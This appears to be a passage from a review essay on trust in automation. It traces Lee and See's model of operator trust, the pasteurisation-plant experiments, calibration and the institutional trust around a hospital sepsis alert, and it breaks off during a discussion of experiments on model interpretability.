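# Trust in automation: from the individual operator to the institution

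## Who trusts, what is trusted and who understands the machine

Research on trust in automation examines why people rely on machines that do work for them, and why they sometimes refuse to. Its early subjects were pilots and plant operators, who sat in front of a machine, watched it run and could switch it off. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definition of trust is among the most cited, uses "automation" for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That includes programs that rank job applicants as well as autopilots.

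Most people who depend on such a program will never see how it works. Someone else, such as its maker, an auditor or a government office, says it is fit for use, and they accept that or don't. Whether they are right to trust it is hard to say clearly, because the word "trust" combines three questions: who gets hurt if the program fails, what exactly that person is trusting, and who has the understanding that could justify the trust. Confusing these questions does little harm in a cockpit, because the pilot is on board, trusts the autopilot itself, and has trained and flown with it. In a hospital, the person at risk, the person who decides to rely on the program and the people who understand it may never meet.

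### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its output. Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, and people also follow systems that they claim to distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their judgments about equally in response to both. Inferring reliance from attitude surveys, or trust from usage logs, therefore rests on weak evidence.

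Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability to do what people trust it to do. Everett and colleagues stress that people infer it from limited cues and can overestimate or underestimate it.

Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine, as they can on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust needs a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reply that people rely on the technology and also trust its supplier. Lee and See's definition is loose enough to cover both. The objection is still useful because it draws attention to the people behind the machine.

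In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much. Lee and See cite the pilots who failed to take over as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship ran aground. Disuse is relying too little, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", a failure by designers and managers rather than operators, in which they automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform.

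They trace much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the condition they want to detect is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 emergency department patients have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. An alert that catches 80% of them finds 16. If it also fires for 6.5% of the other 980, it adds about 64 false alarms, and only one alert in five is right. The inputs are invented, but the proportion is close to that of real systems. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of clinicians' views, lists frequent false alarms and the fatigue that follows among the reasons some clinicians give for distrusting sepsis alerts.

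### Why nobody can read the rule

Older sepsis alerts were rules that a programmer typed in. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one that fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction, which a nurse could have checked by hand. A learned neural network instead takes in a list of numbers (temperature, heart rate, laboratory results, age), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces a single risk score. Programmers write the arithmetic and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the weights. They usually start out random, and a training program repeatedly runs the network on the records of past patients, compares its scores with what happened to those patients,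 and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The same code, given other records, would produce a network that predicts something else, so reading every line of it would not show which patients set off the alert. Anyone with the file can also look at the weights, but there are a great many of them, they act together on every score, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "suspect sepsis when blood pressure falls". Duenser and Douglas conclude that these systems may be more likely than other software to behave in unanticipated ways.

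The designers do know which records the network was trained on and how often it is right on new patients. They can also test which inputs affect its output. Henry and colleagues describe a system that starred the most important measurements behind each alert. Its developers found them by replacing a patient's value with the population average and seeing how much the risk score changed. This identifies the measurements that mattered but not the rule that combined them.

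### A sepsis alert and the people around it

The example here is an invented hospital that has bought a sepsis alert built on a network of this kind, but most of what follows has a real counterpart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on COMPOSER, a network that went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego in December 2022. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who worked with TREWS, another alert based on machine learning. On April 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates medical devices, cleared a sepsis alert from the company Bayesian Health. The trade publication Medical Device Network identifies this alert as part of the TREWS platform.

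The nurse is the operator, the person who works with the system and decides from moment to moment whether to rely on it. At UC San Diego, a warning appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had crossed a threshold, along with the main factors behind the score. She could answer that she suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that she would notify a doctor at once. Unlike the model, she can see the patient, but she sees very little of the alert's track record. Boussina and colleagues counted 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and earlier work at the same threshold had found about 20% of alerts correct. If that rate held, a nurse met a correct alert roughly once every three months, so she could learn only slowly how reliable the alerts were. False alarms take her time and attention, and dismissing a warning that proves right might damage her professional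 standing.

None of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked fixed thresholds. They did not think that understanding its reasoning in a given case would change their decisions. They judged it by their own experience with it, endorsements from colleagues and department heads, and validation studies. One described using the tool as "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". They all worked at one hospital where the system had caught on, and Bayesian Health is among the paper's listed affiliations, so staff on other wards may be harder to persuade.

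The committee that bought the alert has the vendor's documents and the published studies, and it can insist on a trial on the hospital's own patients. UC San Diego built its model in-house, but its routine shows how much an organisation can observe without inspecting the network's internals. Doctors reviewed the outputs in a silent trial before launch. Afterwards, a dashboard tracked the incoming data for drift, and every two weeks staff checked how many cases the model caught and how many of its alerts were right. A hospital that skips these checks has only the vendor's figures. Boussina and colleagues recall that University of Michigan researchers found a widely used commercial sepsis score performed substantially worse than its maker had reported. The committee has patients, money and the hospital's reputation at stake.

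The vendor holds the weights, the training records and the test results, and has a commercial reason to present them favorably. The vendor's engineers cannot see what happens on the ward unless the hospital sends data back. The vendor can lose customers over a bad alert.

An outside assessor who examines the alert and gives a verdict on it sees only what the vendor or the hospital agrees to show, which may be just documents or may be the network's scores on a set of test patients. The assessor risks its reputation on the verdict, and may also risk its next contract if the firm being examined pays for the assessment.

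As the regulator, FDA stands to lose credibility if the Bayesian Health device does harm. It sees what the company submits and, later, the reports of harm that manufacturers must file. FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to Sepsis ImmunoScore, a product already on sale. Sepsis ImmunoScore makes one prediction from 22 measurements, for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. The Bayesian Health device uses 115 measurements, runs continuously over adults in acute care whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and produces a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High", which staff should not treat as the sole basis for a judgment. In its letter, FDA permitted sale for that purpose and said the finding does not mean the device complies with the other requirements of federal law. Bayesian Health (2026) made a broader claim than equivalence in its press release, where it wrote of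 "a validated, real-time layer".

Some software never reaches the regulator because a 2016 law removed certain decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's view of which ones. The training provider CITI Program interprets this guidance as keeping sepsis alarms under regulation. National Law Review notes that FDA removed most of its earlier language on time-critical decisions, which makes the boundary a little less certain.

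The patient is the decision subject, the person who is affected by the output but neither chose the system nor operates it. She may not know that the alert exists. The ethics board at UC San Diego waived informed consent for the study. Yet she has the most to lose, since each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital after the launch, compared with an expected 11.4%, or about 22 additional survivors in five months. They compared periods before and after the launch rather than assigning patients at random, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. They also did not measure what happened to patients who set off the alert without having sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

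### What each of them trusts

The nurse trusts or distrusts a flag on a screen, while the committee trusts a firm. The patient has never heard of the alert, so she can hardly trust or distrust it. She trusts the hospital, or more vaguely the system that licenses or approves hospitals, nurses and medical devices. In Lee and See's account, the thing a person trusts can be as broad as an institution or as narrow as one mode of one controller. They cite evidence that general trust does not reliably go with trust in a particular partner. Duenser and Douglas similarly note that people can distrust a company and still trust the regulations its product complies with.

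"Institution" can mean an organisation, such as a hospital or the FDA, or a settled set of rules and roles, such as the licensing of nurses or the law on medical devices, which outlasts the people and even the organisations that carry it out. Lee and See give an example of the second sense: people trust an engineer whose ability they know nothing about, because education and regulation govern everyone in that role. From here on, the word means rules and roles unless an organisation is specified.

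Rules of this sort can support trust only if they keep some connection with how well the machine works. According to Lee and See, an operator's trust rests on the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). The nurse has seen a little of the alert's performance, knows almost nothing about its process and has other people's word for its purpose. Her trust could still be warranted, meaning that the alert's trustworthiness causes it, if the committee, the assessor and the regulator would notice a bad alert and their finding would reach her. The patient depends on the same checks and is even less able to test them. It remains an open question how much of a theory about an operator who learns to understand a machine still holds when that understanding is divided among institutions, and the people who rely on the machine or live with its results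 have none of it.

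## Lee and See's model of the operator, 1987 to 2004

The theory of an operator who learns to understand a machine came largely from experiments in which one person ran a simulated plant and decided whether to leave its controls to the computer. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had suggested in 1975 that trust might guide how people use machines, much as it guides how they deal with one another. Bonnie Muir developed the idea from 1987 on, basing her account on two theories about people.

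She took the content of trust from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 had described it as a set of expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist. They expect others to perform their roles competently, and they expect some of them to put duty before self-interest, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write Muir's version as a sum:

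Trust = E(persistence) + E(competence) + E(responsibility)

where E stands for what the operator expects of the machine. In a sum, a high value in one place makes up for a low value in another, so an operator who thought a machine superbly competent could trust it a good deal while expecting no responsibility from anyone. Muir also proposed a regression that gives each expectation its own weight and includes their products. Competence could then count for less where the operator expects little responsibility.

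To explain how trust grows, Muir drew on Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, psychologists who studied close relationships. In their account, trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith, a general judgment that the partner will come through. Muir predicted that operators would go through the same stages with a machine.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes by having people run a simulated, semi-automatic plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants could do a job such as running a pump themselves or hand it to an automatic controller. Lee and See call such a set-up a microworld, a simplified copy of a real system that keeps only the essentials so that an experimenter can control them.

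According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Lee and Moray measured performance as the plant's total output divided by its total input, and introduced both transient and continuous faults. Trust fell after a fault and recovered once a transient fault had passed, but both changes took several trials. Under a continuous fault, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

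Lee and Moray first fitted linear regressions that predicted trust from the current trial's performance and from whether a fault had occurred. Both mattered. But a regression of this kind has no memory, and it would predict the same trust for a participant who had just sat through ten bad trials as for one who had seen none. So they added the previous trial:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

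T(t) is trust after trial t, P is performance, F marks a fault and a(t) is random noise. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The number φ₁ is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the last trial's performance and faults still affect trust. Because some trust carries over from each trial to the next, a fault continues to affect trust after its repair, a little less each time. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray never tested the assumption that these terms simply add together, and that the equation needs measurements of performance and faults that are available in few settings outside this experiment.

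In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) went beyond trust ratings to study what operators did. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that a first-order time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The dissertation's own figures are 60.9% to 86.5%, for the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Besides trust, the model included operators' confidence in their own manual control and each operator's standing bias for or against automation. The percentages are therefore not the share of reliance that trust alone explains, though a quick reading of the 2004 summary would suggest so. The result looks more reliable than a single good fit because Lee repeated it under different fault conditions, and the biases he estimated from behaviour matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

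Operators' reliance on automation also depended a good deal on their self-confidence. Those with little trust in an automatic controller and high confidence in themselves tended to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. Lee and See cite similar findings. When a car's navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

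Muir and Moray published two experiments in 1996, again with a simulated plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, rejected it when they distrusted it, and watched it less the more they trusted it. Lee likewise found that his operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. In the evidence that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error did, presumably because an operator can correct for an error that is always the same.

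The juice plant was simulated, so participants who ran it badly had little to lose, even though the definition of trust that this research produced includes vulnerability. Lee and See respond to concerns about artificial settings by citing field studies of cockpits, ships and process plants, where trust also helped to explain how people used automation. Those studies show that the concept applies outside the laboratory, but the numbers come from the simulator.

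### From belief to reliance

By 2004 researchers were using the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. Lee and See ordered these using a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour.

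The nurse with the sepsis alert believes that its last few warnings were right and that her colleagues think well of the system. These beliefs lead to her trust, which is a feeling that the alert will help her catch sepsis. She intends to call a doctor the next time it fires. When it does, another patient is collapsing two beds away, and she doesn't call. This would look like distrust in the usage records, but she didn't call because the ward had no second nurse.

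In Lee and See's model, different factors affect each step. Reputation, gossip and the features of the interface shape beliefs. Culture, organisational structure and a person's general readiness to trust affect how beliefs turn into trust. Trust then combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on to form the intention, though a lack of time or a mistake in the settings can still prevent the behaviour. A general readiness to trust is not the same as gullibility. In one study they cite, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they say this still needs investigation.

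Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Most researchers used this definition at the time, and it describes a point one step further along the chain than Lee and See's. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that the two definitions describe neighbouring parts of one process. A person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against the risk of doing without it, and is then willing or unwilling to use it.

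### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide an operator's beliefs about a machine into beliefs about its performance, process and purpose, three bases of trust that Lee and Moray named in 1992. They define performance as the automation's current and past operation, including its reliability. Process is how well its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is the degree to which people use it within the range its designers intended. Lee and See sort the terms of 14 earlier works, most of them about trust between people, under these headings. For instance, they place Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms ability, integrity and benevolence under performance, process and purpose respectively.

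There is some evidence that operators distinguish between the bases of trust. When participants rated a pasteurisation system on three scales, changes in how well it ran showed up most in their ratings of performance, while the presence of a fault showed up most in their ratings of process.

Purpose and benevolence are the loosest match. Purpose concerns whether people use the machine as its designers intended, whereas benevolence concerns whether the other party wishes you well. A program built to overcharge customers is used as intended when it overcharges them. In a cockpit or a dairy, the designer and the operator mostly want the same thing, so the difference seldom shows.

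Lee and See recognized a related difficulty, that machines have no intentions. Loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, but automation can have neither. They answer that automation "embodies the intentionality of the designers". An operator who trusts a controller's purpose is therefore relying on what its engineers intended, provided someone has told her what that was. Philosophers who say that people rely on machines and trust only their suppliers would largely agree. Lee and See add that people may ascribe motives to a machine that talks, which gives designers a way to raise trust without improving the machine.

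A machine is also unaware that someone is deciding whether to trust it, whereas people often behave well because they know this. To test whether this difference matters, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a pasteurisation plant and let them delegate the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The supposed operator was in fact the same controller. Trust developed in much the same way in both conditions and dropped quickly when performance got worse. But the decision to delegate followed trust more closely when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed colleague, it also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. One explanation is that operators feel they share responsibility with a colleague but not with a machine.

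Operators also infer one basis of trust from another. If a pump always delivers slightly too much, an operator might infer from this performance that the controller works from a wrong setting, and from the setting that its designers had thinner juice in mind. Conversely, if she knows what the controller is for, she can guess how it works and predict when it will fail. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what the operator sees (poor correspondence) or with each other (poor coherence). Their example of incoherence is a manager whose actions contradict his stated intentions. Trust that rests on several bases tends to hold up better than trust that rests on one, and trust in motives is less fragile than trust in reliability alone. Operators can reason this way only if they can find out something about the mechanism, so human-factors researchers later had to revise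 the model for learned systems, whose workings are harder to discover.

The bases of trust can develop in different orders. Muir had predicted that trust would start with predictability and end with faith, but in her experiment with Moray the order was reversed, with faith important at the beginning. This is consistent with Lee and See's model, in which performance, process and purpose are kinds of information and an operator uses whichever she gets. New machines come with a clear statement of their purpose but no track record, so trust based on purpose can come first. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation's purpose and trusted it on that basis from the start.

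The reversal is less certain than it looked in 2004. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), a group that does not include John Lee, followed Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's explanation allows any order, so this result does not count against it, but studies of the order alone can hardly confirm it either. A better test would vary the information people receive and check whether the basis of their trust changes with it.

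### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See's first advice to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits the machine.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, may lead to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them, may lead to disuse.

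Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 20% of the time in the emergency department and 80% of the time in intensive care. A nurse who works in both puts her confidence in the alert at 45% in the emergency department and 55% in intensive care. Her confidence is right on average, but its resolution is poor because it barely reflects the fourfold difference in accuracy.

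Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the machine and a particular moment. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each mode or controller as far as it deserves, whatever she thinks of the rest. The simulator studies clearly showed this, since a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, for instance in the hours after a hospital changes its laboratory software. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only long-term changes in capability.

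The scheme puts trust and capability on the same scale, which is hard to do in practice because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 has no obvious counterpart in litres of juice. Researchers can say that trust rose when reliability rose, or that one group trusted a system more than another did. To say that a particular operator trusts a system exactly enough, they need some further standard, such as whether her decisions to rely on it had good results.

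Wisniewski and colleagues raise a different objection, that a person whose trust is calibrated can still make the wrong decision. A driver may judge an outdated navigation system accurately and still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads. They would therefore call trust appropriate only when the person makes the right decision. Lee and See's model can account for this driver because self-confidence enters it at the step after trust. They would say that her trust is appropriate but her reliance is not. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "appropriate", but it also matters in practice, because an organisation that measures only how well its staff's trust is calibrated will miss mistakes of this kind.

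### Analysis, analogy and feeling

The same fact about a machine can affect an operator's trust in different ways. Lee and See describe an analytic process in which the operator uses evidence to work out how the machine is likely to behave and what she stands to gain or lose. They think this process is useful for determining how much trust is justified, but doubt that it describes how people come to trust, since experts seldom calculate or compare every alternative.

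The analogical route takes less effort. The operator puts the machine in a category and gives it the trust that the category usually deserves. She may have formed the category from her own experience, from what intermediaries tell her, or from standards and procedures. What other people say can affect how an operator responds even when it is false. People respond to warnings more slowly after experiencing false alarms, but in one experiment Bliss, Dunn and Fuller counteracted this with gossip that understated the false alarm rate.

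Lee and See give the most weight to feeling, describing trust as ultimately an emotional response that analysis and analogy both influence. In their account, feeling affects analysis more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from neurological studies of a gambling task. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can still reason but do badly at the task, because they respond to immediate prospects and neglect long-term consequences. Healthy players began to avoid the risky choices, and showed a stress response in their skin when about to make one, before they could say which choices were risky. Nobody had tested the suggestion that these gambling results also apply to trust in a pump controller.

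Evidence from workplaces and screens bears more directly on trust in automation. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed a boiler operator who had judged his furnace by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. After his work moved to a computerised control room, he told her, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". Lee and See also report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one less so, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Neither the photographs nor the pictures had any bearing on whether the content was right. This complicates the model's practical use, because it is hard to design a display that informs operators about performance, process and purpose without also affecting their feelings.

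### Learning by relying

Operators form their beliefs about a machine mostly by watching it run, and they often have to use it to do that. Their behaviour therefore affects their beliefs, as well as the reverse. An operator who trusts a controller uses it, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who distrusts it takes over by hand, learns nothing more about it and has no reason to change her mind. Lee and See point out that two people with almost the same initial trust can end up using full automatic control and full manual control respectively, only because one of them used the machine on the first day.

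The strength of the feedback loop between trust and reliance depends on the machine. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, contrast radar with the automatic sorter of a photocopier. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working without relying on it, but people can see how well the sorter works only when someone uses it.

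The sepsis alert lies somewhere in between. A nurse can examine the patient each time it fires, whether or not she believes the warning. It is harder for her to check whether the alert was right not to fire, because she is unlikely to look for sepsis in every patient it doesn't flag. Human-factors researchers distinguish complying with a warning from relying on the absence of one, and the evidence a nurse gathers is mostly about warnings.

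Lee and See write that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes over time. They give it in words, and its simplest form is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is the automation's capability, and τ (tau) is the time constant. The left side is the speed at which trust changes. On the right is the gap between capability and trust, divided by τ. Trust rises when it lies below capability and falls when it lies above, and it moves fastest when the gap is widest. After a lasting change in capability, 63% of the gap has closed by the time τ has passed, and 37% remains. A small τ means that trust follows the machine closely, which is high temporal specificity. A large τ means inertia: the operator is still reacting to the machine of last week.

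Gao and Lee print a version that moves in steps:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + noise

Here s is the fraction of the gap that closes in one step, and B(n) is what the operator believes about the automation's capability. In an invented example without noise, s is 0.2, which corresponds to a τ of about four and a half trials, and trust and believed capability both start at 8. If a fault lowers believed capability to 3 for a single trial, trust drops to 7, then recovers to 7.2 and 7.4 and rises slowly towards 8. If the fault persists, trust falls to 7, 6.2 and 5.6, and is about 3.5 after ten trials. Lee and Moray found the same pattern, with the largest effect at once and a remainder spread over later trials.

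The replacement of C by B is more than a detail. In the differential equation trust is drawn towards what the machine can do, as though the operator could see it. Gao and Lee let trust follow her belief instead, and the belief follows the machine only while information is available:

B(n) = B(n−1) + b₁[C(n−1) − B(n−1)] when she can observe the automation

B(n) = B(n−1) + b₀[B₀ − B(n−1)] when she cannot

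b₁ expresses how clearly the interface conveys capability. B₀ is the operator's initial belief, and b₀ is how strongly that belief pulls her back. When she switches off the photocopier's sorter, the second line applies, and her opinion of the sorter drifts back to where it began, whatever happens to the sorter from then on. With these rules, Gao and Lee's simulated operators reproduced the inertia of trust and its uneven, self-reinforcing changes. Such a simulation shows that the assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but not that real operators produce it in the same way.

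A single time constant also leaves out several effects that Lee and See report. Bad experiences affect trust more than good ones, and a machine that starts out unreliable and improves is trusted less than one that was reliable from the start. With one τ, trust would rise as readily as it falls, and the effect of a poor start would fade like that of any other experience. Some evidence also suggests that trust collapses below a certain level of reliability, though estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. The equation is best treated as a first approximation that captures the inertia of trust.

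The loop can also lead to overtrust. An operator with several jobs to do stops watching a machine that hardly ever fails, so her trust can keep growing despite the failures she misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that such operators were poor at detecting faults, while operators whose only task was to monitor caught almost all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults also found poor detection among operators with several tasks. In a flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting faults after they had done the engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes. Moray partly defended the inattentive operator, arguing that watching takes effort and that someone who weighs that effort against the chance of a failure will sometimes be right to look away.

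### Rules, contracts and reputations

Everything so far concerns one person and one machine, but Lee and See also took a good deal about institutions from organisational research. Their example of the engineer, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, comes from the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer. They also adopt Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth's distinction between interpersonal trust, which rests on shared values, and institutional trust, which rests on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules. Regulations and the possibility of going to court constrain how others can behave, which makes it more reasonable to trust strangers.

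Lee and See were more interested in where this kind of trust fails. Rules can raise people's expectations for normal operation, but can do harm in abnormal situations. After someone violates fundamental values, more rules do not restore trust and may damage it further. Trust that depends on a role or category is fragile because the assurances behind it cover ordinary conditions and may lapse in others. Lee and See's clearest example is a study by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which binding contracts defined the parties' roles. Trust declined substantially when the researchers removed the contracts.

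One possible explanation resembles the operator's loop. While a contract binds the other party, you learn little from its good behaviour about how it would act without one, just as an operator learns nothing about the reliability of a controller that is switched off. The study concerns people dealing with people, and Lee and See say only that similar effects may occur with automation. Their example is computer etiquette, where polite or familiar behaviour leads users to put a machine in the wrong category and expect too much of it. They do not discuss certificates, inspections or laws about the machine itself.

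Institutional factors appear in two places in the model. Organisational structure, reputation and gossip belong to the context, a group of factors at the top of Lee and See's diagram that influence what the operator believes and how readily she trusts. Contracts, rules and roles belong to the analogical route, where they help her decide what category the machine or its makers fall into. In both places, the institution supplies information and the operator decides how much to trust the machine. Calibration is therefore how well her trust matches the machine's capabilities. The diagram has no term for how well a regulator's verdict matches those capabilities, although an operator who relies on that verdict can be better calibrated than it is only by luck.

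It was a natural choice because they wanted to explain why pilots and plant operators rely on automation too much or too little, and in those jobs a single person can engage the machine or take over. Their definition of trust refers to an individual's goals. They also thought that trust matters most where procedures are not enough. It "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", and it is less important in stable organisations that run by fixed procedures, since these leave less uncertainty. They cite cross-national research to support the same idea. In one explanation, Japanese business relations depend less on trust because stable mutual commitments already make partners' behaviour fairly certain. On this view a strong institution reduces the need for trust. But people can also trust the institution itself, as in the case of the engineer, and Lee and See use both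 ideas without working out how they fit together.

The available evidence also focused on the individual operator. Most experiments on trust in automation had used microworlds, which test how a person responds to a machine over a few hours or days. Lee and See warn that judgments by category develop from people, procedures and long experience, so laboratory results about them may not apply to real workplaces. Experiments with the pasteurisation plant therefore provided the least evidence about the part of the model that involves institutions. Lee and See also write that very little research had examined individual, organisational or cultural context in trust in automation.

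Lee and See also address their remedies to the operator and to the people who design for her or train her. They recommend showing the automation's past performance and how it varied with the situation, revealing intermediate results, explaining what the system is for, and simplifying the algorithms, even at some loss of performance. They call automation "trustworthy" if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if it lets people form well-fitted trust in it. Very capable systems may need algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and Lee and See think a simpler, less capable machine will sometimes give better results because its operator knows when to overrule it. Giving up capability for this reason is worthwhile only if preventing accidents depends on the operator's understanding.

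Lee and See recognized that several people may share the job of managing a system. Each then has to judge both the machine and the colleague who might take over from it. Lee and See use the term "meta trust" for one person's confidence that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. A nurse who uses a sepsis alert because her department head endorses it relies on something similar. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that research had not yet considered how trust evolves in groups that share responsibility for automation.

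## Learned systems that operators cannot read, 2015 to 2021

In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when complex automation makes a complete understanding impractical. They still assumed that an operator could find out something about the mechanism, and wrote that she will tend to trust automation whose algorithms "can be understood" and seem able to achieve her goals. This assumption was reasonable in a pasteurisation plant, because an engineer had chosen the rule that ran the pump, and so an engineer could put it in a manual, explain it in plainer words or replace it with a simpler one.

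A learned network has no such rule, so the nurse with the sepsis alert gets almost no information about process. When the alert misses one septic patient, she also has little idea which others it will miss, whereas an operator can predict the errors of a pump that always delivers too much.

### Giving the user an explanation

Computer scientists first tried to restore the process information. One way was to build simpler models, an approach that Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call model-based interpretability. A doctor can memorise a points system or follow a short decision tree from top to bottom. The model has to be simple enough for its audience and still fit the data. Simplifying it sometimes reduces accuracy, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, cite evidence that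 simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Even a simple type of model can become hard to read as it grows. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to interpret than other models.

Other researchers kept the network and explained its outputs afterwards. A popular program called LIME runs the network on many altered copies of one input and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. Suppose a network rates a beer review as 80% likely to be favourable. LIME deletes words at random and finds that the score drops most when "lovely" is missing, so it highlights "lovely". The weighted sum approximates the network's behaviour on variations of this review, but it may be wrong about the next review, and it doesn't show how the network arrived at the score.

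The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention, added to the demand for explanations by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms.

### What users did with the explanations

Much of this work assumed that people who understand a model better also know better when to follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. The model added a fixed dollar amount for each bathroom and each square foot, so it was about as readable as a model can be. Some participants saw these dollar amounts (the clear model), while others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price (the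 black box). The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, each participant guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following it would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

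The researchers chose the last apartment because the model would price it much too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The effect was small. A conversion from the published test statistics suggests that showing the model's workings accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers, and about 3% in a second experiment, where 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to the US median.

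Next, the researchers had 1,000 people price all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then let them revise. They measured each revision as the weight of advice:

W = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a W of 0.5. W did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, or between the black box labelled "Model" and the same black box labelled "Human Expert". This time, people with the clear model corrected its mistakes as well as the other participants did.

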